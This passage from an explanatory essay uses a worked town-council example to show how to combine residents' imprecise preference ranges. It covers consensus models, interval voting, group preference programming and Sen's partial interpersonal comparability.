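| Keith | 1.2 to 2 | 1.2 to 2 |
| Lena | 1.6 to 3 | 1.2 to 2.25 |

The three ranges now overlap from 1.5 to 2, where the clinic is at least as good as the sports park. Joan and Lena disagreed about travel times, not about how much a minute matters. If they had both known the correct figure from the start, Joan would have had no comparable reason to move towards Lena.

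### Finding out whose answers to trust

If the residents are estimating a shared value, the council would like to give more weight to those who know more. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, estimates people's knowledge without an answer key. It assumes that people who know the right answers agree, while people who guess agree only by chance.

In the original model for true-or-false questions, the rate at which two people agree, corrected for guessing, is the product of their competences. Suppose the corrected rates are 0.72 for Joan and Keith, 0.36 for Joan and Lena, and 0.32 for Keith and Lena. The square of Joan's competence is then 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32, or 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Keith's is 0.8 and Lena's is 0.4. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes a similar procedure for answers on a rating scale, in which the analyst calculates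 competence from a table of who agrees with whom and weights each person's answers by it.

The council can't do this with a single question, because it needs many answers to measure how often two people agree. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes the same limitation in consensus models. Its own model can handle a single question because it also uses people's predictions of others' answers.

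### A consensus model for ranges

Kloft (2024) presented a version of the theory for ranges as the Interval Truth Model. Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025), in *The Interval Consensus Model*, published it under its new name. It needs answers on a scale from 0 to 1, so the residents' ratios have to become weights on health. Writing L and U for the ends of a range on this scale, the model describes the range by two numbers:

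location = √(1/2) × log(L / (1 − U)),

width = √(2/3) × log((U − L) / √(L(1 − U))).

The location compares the space to the left of the range with the space to its right. The width compares the range with the space around it, so a range of 0.1 counts as wider near an end of the scale, where there is less room on one side, than in the middle. If a range touches an end of the scale or has no width, the logarithms are undefined, so the analyst first adds a small constant to all three parts: the left space, the range and the right space.

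Each question j has a consensus location Tⱼ and a consensus width Wⱼ. Person i then answers with

location = aᵢ(Tⱼ + error) + bᵢ,

width = Wⱼ + error + cᵢ.

The errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1 / (skill of person i × clarity of question j). Skill and clarity each have separate values for location and width. The other terms are biases. A person with a large aᵢ gives answers too near the ends of the scale, bᵢ shifts all of a person's ranges left or right, and cᵢ makes them all too wide or too narrow.

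| Resident | Range as weights | Location | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 0.500 to 0.583 | 0.13 | −1.39 |
| Keith | 0.545 to 0.667 | 0.35 | −1.03 |
| Lena | 0.615 to 0.750 | 0.64 | −0.87 |
| Plain average | 0.558 to 0.670 | 0.37 | −1.10 |

Expressed as a ratio, the plain average ranges from 1.26 to 2.03, so the choice is undecided again. Kloft and colleagues say the model amounts to this kind of average when it can't estimate people's skills precisely.

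Skills and biases start to matter when people answer more questions. If there are no biases and the errors in location and width are unrelated, the best estimate weights each person by the square of their skill. Even if Joan were three times as skilled as the others, the consensus would be 1.07 to 1.55, which still includes 1.5.

Correcting a bias can have a larger effect. Suppose Lena's other answers show that she shifts every range by 0.5 towards whichever attribute the question names first. Her corrected range would be about 0.88 to 1.59. All three ranges would then overlap from 1.2 to 1.4, and the sports park would win.

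The model fixes the average bias at zero, so it can't detect a bias that everyone shares. If all three residents overstate health by the same amount, the consensus overstates it too.

### How well the model does

Kloft and colleagues tested the model on simulated data from 10 to 200 people answering 5 to 40 questions. Its estimates of the consensus were closer to the truth than simple means and medians in all 16 combinations, which was expected because the model itself had generated the data. The simulations are more useful for planning a survey. Going from 10 to 50 people roughly halved the error, while adding questions helped only a little. Estimating each person's skill takes more questions, and they recommend more than 20.

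They also reanalysed the ranges that 209 people, mainly psychology students, gave for the probabilities they associate with 16 expressions such as "seldom" and "often". Three of these have a clear meaning: "never", "always" and "fifty-fifty chance". The model's consensus for "never" and "always" was close to 0% and 100%, whereas the medians were closer to the middle of the scale because of some respondents' answers. Most of the people with the lowest estimated skill did not centre their range for "fifty-fifty chance" on 50%, so the skill estimates did help identify people who were answering carelessly.

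This model suits the meaning of words because the meaning people share may itself be a range. "Often", for example, could mean anything from 60% to 80%. But the average ratio among a town's residents is a single number, and Kloft and colleagues say researchers need a new model for that case, with an assumption about where in a range each person's best guess lies. Until then, a council could ask for a best guess along with the two bounds.

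### Unusual values can look like poor answers

A consensus model attributes answers that differ from everyone else's to low skill or bias. This is reasonable when the question is what "always" means, but not when it is how much someone cares about her health. If Lena is ill and health matters more to her than to her neighbours, the model may give her answers less weight or shift them towards the others'. If every question names health first, the model can't distinguish her concern for health from a habit of favouring the first option.

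A partial remedy is to allow for more than one consensus. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends a model that sorts people into groups, each with its own shared answers. If 30 residents answer like Lena on many questions, the model can identify them as a group. It has more trouble with one person who disagrees with everybody, because her answers could come from unusual values or from inattention.

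When a single consensus explains only a small share of the variation in agreement, the council should doubt that one set of answers fits everyone. A large share is less informative, because people can agree on most questions and still differ on the one that decides between the plans.

### Counting people

If the residents' values differ, the council can take a vote. Joan would vote for the sports park and Lena for the clinic, so Keith's vote would decide the result. The council only needs to ask him whether health matters at least 1.5 times as much as amenity. If the residents shared one value, it would be more urgent to find out why Joan and Lena disagree.

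Keith may be unable to answer because his preference is imprecise. He would then accept either plan, so each plan would be acceptable to two of the three residents, and the vote would be a tie.

People can also vote with the ranges themselves. In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025), Springham, Elkind and colleagues study elections with several winners in which the candidates are on a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter approves all the candidates within some interval. Suppose the council has two plots to fill and many designs, each suited to a particular ratio, and each resident approves the designs within his or her range. Under the fairness condition they use, a group of at least half the voters deserves one of the two places if its members all approve the same unchosen design, so at least one member must approve a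 chosen design.

| Designs chosen | Who approves at least one | Fair under this condition? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 and 1.1 | Joan | No, because Keith and Lena both approve 1.8 and have nothing |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | Joan and Keith | Yes, although Lena has nothing |
| 1.3 and 1.8 | All three | Yes |

Here the council can choose both 1.3 and 1.8, whereas an analyst intersecting ranges would have to decide which is closer to the truth.

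Voters answer questions such as "Do you approve this one?" and "Are all the designs you approve between these two?" instead of going through every design. Springham and colleagues prove that the average number of questions per voter needn't grow with the number of candidates, and grows only slowly with the number of places to fill and the number of separate groups, such as parties, among the voters. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows how voters' endpoints are distributed in each group. The ranges also mean something different here than in the council's original question, because they show which designs a voter accepts rather than how unsure she is about her weights.

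### Negotiating from a group range

Group preference programming combines everyone's answers into one range, from the lowest to the highest. For the three residents, the group range is 1 to 3, the same range the first resident gave when the council consulted her alone. She gave a range because she couldn't state her own preference more exactly, whereas most of the group's range comes from disagreement among the residents.

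If one plan dominates another over the whole group range, every member prefers the first. The council can therefore drop the garden whether or not the residents share a value. Punkka notes that people who disagree about numbers may still agree about which attribute matters more. For some choices, that agreement can be enough. All three residents think health matters at least as much as amenity, and in the first example the council could have chosen the park over the flower garden on that basis alone.

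To narrow the range, the members discuss the comparisons on which they differ most. *On-Line Group Decision Support by Preference Programming in Traffic Planning* (Hämäläinen and Pöyhönen, 1996) describes a trial of this approach with 40 students in nine groups. Each group had to choose between plans for the Helsinki area that emphasised cars, public transport or the environment. In four groups, the members first worked out their own preferences as single numbers on separate computers, and the software combined them into ranges. The other five groups started with a joint model that contained no preferences.

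Five groups agreed on one plan, but in two of these everyone had favoured that plan from the start. Two groups considered the car plan and the environmental plan equally good, and two reached no decision. Opinions changed a lot in some groups. If the members had voted at the beginning, four groups would have chosen public transport, but none chose it after the discussions.

Hämäläinen and Pöyhönen measured the average width of each group's ranges, on a scale from 0 to 1, once the group had combined its members' answers or completed its first joint evaluation. From that point, the average width fell in five groups, in one case from 0.42 to 0.14, and hardly changed in the other four. Most of the students said the ranges helped direct the discussion. But the study had no comparison group without the software, and the students didn't have to live with the plan they chose.

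With this method, the group doesn't have to decide how much each member's opinion counts, but the most extreme members set the bounds. Hämäläinen and Pöyhönen warn that people can exploit this by exaggerating. For example, the clinic is ahead at the centre of the group's range of weights, 0.625. If Joan exaggerates by changing her lower bound from 1 to 0.5, the centre falls to about 0.54 and the sports park moves ahead. The method therefore works best when people answer truthfully and want to reach agreement.

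### Recovering two people's values from anonymous answers

A supermarket may know that it has two types of customer without knowing which type gave which answer. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst can still recover both value functions with a finite number of questions. Each question asks for the amount that would make two options equally good, such as the price at which an electric car with a range of 400 km is as good as one with a range of 200 km that costs €30,000. The analyst receives two answers, such as €34,000 and €43,000, without being told who gave which.

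The difficulty is in matching answers to different questions. Suppose two residents say that health matters 1.2 and 2 times as much as amenity, and that quiet matters 0.5 and 2 times as much as amenity. The analyst can find out which answers belong together by asking how much health matters relative to quiet:

| Answers that belong together | Predicted answers about health and quiet |
|---|---|
| 1.2 with 0.5, and 2 with 2 | 2.4 and 1 |
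| 1.2 with 2, and 2 with 0.5 | 0.6 and 4 |

Auriau and colleagues solve the harder problem where value follows a curve made of straight pieces. They find the two customers' exchange rates by asking questions within one piece, and they link the next piece's rates to the earlier ones by asking questions that cross into it.

Their proof requires exact, error-free answers. If the residents gave ranges instead, both ways of matching could fit. Suppose the answers are 1 to 1.4 and 1.6 to 3 for health, and 0.4 to 0.8 and 1.5 to 3 for quiet. If the residents also say health matters 0.6 to 0.9 and 2 to 3 times as much as quiet, the analyst can't tell which answers belong together. The method also assumes there are exactly two value functions, so an analyst can't use it to find out how many there are.

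### Weighing one person's gain against another's loss

A vote doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. To compare total welfare, the council needs to know how a gain for Lena compares with a loss for Joan. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had mostly assumed either that people's welfare is fully comparable or that it isn't comparable at all. Many ordinary judgements require something in between. We can believe that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, without having an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs.

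Sen's approach is to use a range of exchange rates. With two people, option x is at least as good as option y if

[W₁(x) − W₁(y)] + k[W₂(x) − W₂(y)] ≥ 0 for every k in the range,

where W₁ and W₂ are the two people's welfare and k is how much one unit of the second person's welfare is worth in units of the first person's. Only gains and losses need to be comparable, so the council doesn't have to know which of them is better off overall.

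If the exact weight of health is 0.55 for Joan and 0.70 for Lena, both within their ranges, and each person's welfare under a plan is the plan's value to her, then the nurse's cabin is back on the list.

| Plan | Joan's welfare | Lena's welfare | Total if k is 0.6 | Total if k is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.585 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 1.620 |
| Sports park | 0.635 | 0.590 | 0.989 | 1.520 |
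| Nurse's cabin | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.987 | 1.551 |

Joan and Lena rank the three plans in opposite orders, so the council can't rank any pair without comparing their welfare. For every k between 0.6 and 1.5, the clinic has the highest total, but this range doesn't settle the order of the sports park and the cabin. This partial ranking is enough to choose a plan here. If k could be as low as 0.4, the council couldn't rank any pair.

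The council doesn't need to know k precisely, because the clinic beats both other plans whenever k is above 0.5. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) gives a procedure that, under certain assumptions, identifies the least interpersonal comparison needed to rank any two social states. The procedure also gives people more say over the choices they feel more strongly about.

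The calculations so far treat Joan's and Lena's weights as exact. With their full ranges, Joan loses between 0.017 and 0.10 if the council builds the clinic instead of the sports park, and Lena gains between 0.015 and 0.15. The clinic is certain to have the higher total only if k is above 6.5, and the sports park only if k is below 0.11. A reasonable range for k would probably leave the choice open, so asking Joan and Lena more about their preferences may help more than debating how to compare those preferences.

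### Evidence that separates the two cases

If people report a shared value, the spread between their ranges should be small compared with the width of the ranges. But the gap between Joan's range and Lena's is weak evidence against a shared value. If each of three ranges independently has a 90% chance of containing the true ratio, there is a 27% chance that at least one misses it.

More people would make the evidence stronger. Suppose 30 residents answer, ten with each of the three ranges. If they all share one ratio, at least ten ranges miss it. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true ratio, the probability of ten or more misses is only about 1 in 2,200. But if people are overconfident and only 60% of their ranges contain it, the probability is about 82%. The council therefore can't interpret the spread without knowing how reliable the ranges are. They may be unreliable, since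 the intervals that Sempere's participants gave for the same grant by two methods often didn't overlap. Asking questions with known answers, like "fifty-fifty chance" in the study of verbal expressions, would give the council some idea of people's reliability.

Repeating the question shows whether the differences last. If Joan's range is above Lena's the next time, their first disagreement was probably noise. If Joan stays below 1.5 and Lena above it on several occasions, noise is an unlikely explanation, though the difference may still come from a lasting bias. In the German surveys by Braun and colleagues, people's first and second ranges were only moderately correlated, so the differences between people were partly lasting and partly temporary.

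Discussion can show whether a disagreement depends on facts or arguments that one person had and another didn't. But people also change their answers to be agreeable or to finish sooner, so it is useful to check whether separate groups reach the same conclusion. In the traffic study, four groups chose the environmental plan, one chose the car plan, and four chose neither outright. No group chose public transport, which suggests that the discussions brought out similar reasons against it. The split over the other two plans is consistent with the students having different values, though the groups also started with different mixtures of opinion.

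### Why one round may not be enough

A resident's answer depends on her value, any lasting bias, and error that varies from day to day. With one range from each person, the council sees only the combined effect of all three. If the council trusts the widths of the ranges, it can use them to estimate the error, but Joan's range may be narrow because she is overconfident or because she reports only the most likely values.

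A second round separates daily error from lasting differences, but to tell whether those differences come from bias or value, the council has to change something between the rounds. It could give everyone the same information about travel times, reverse the order of the attributes, or ask residents to estimate the town's average ratio as well as give their own. If Joan and Lena agree about the town but differ about themselves, they probably have different values. If they differ by the same amount on both questions, they may be using the scale differently, although different values could produce the same pattern because people tend to assume that others are like them.

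The residents should give their second answers privately, before any discussion, so that the council can distinguish the effect of the new information from the influence of other residents.
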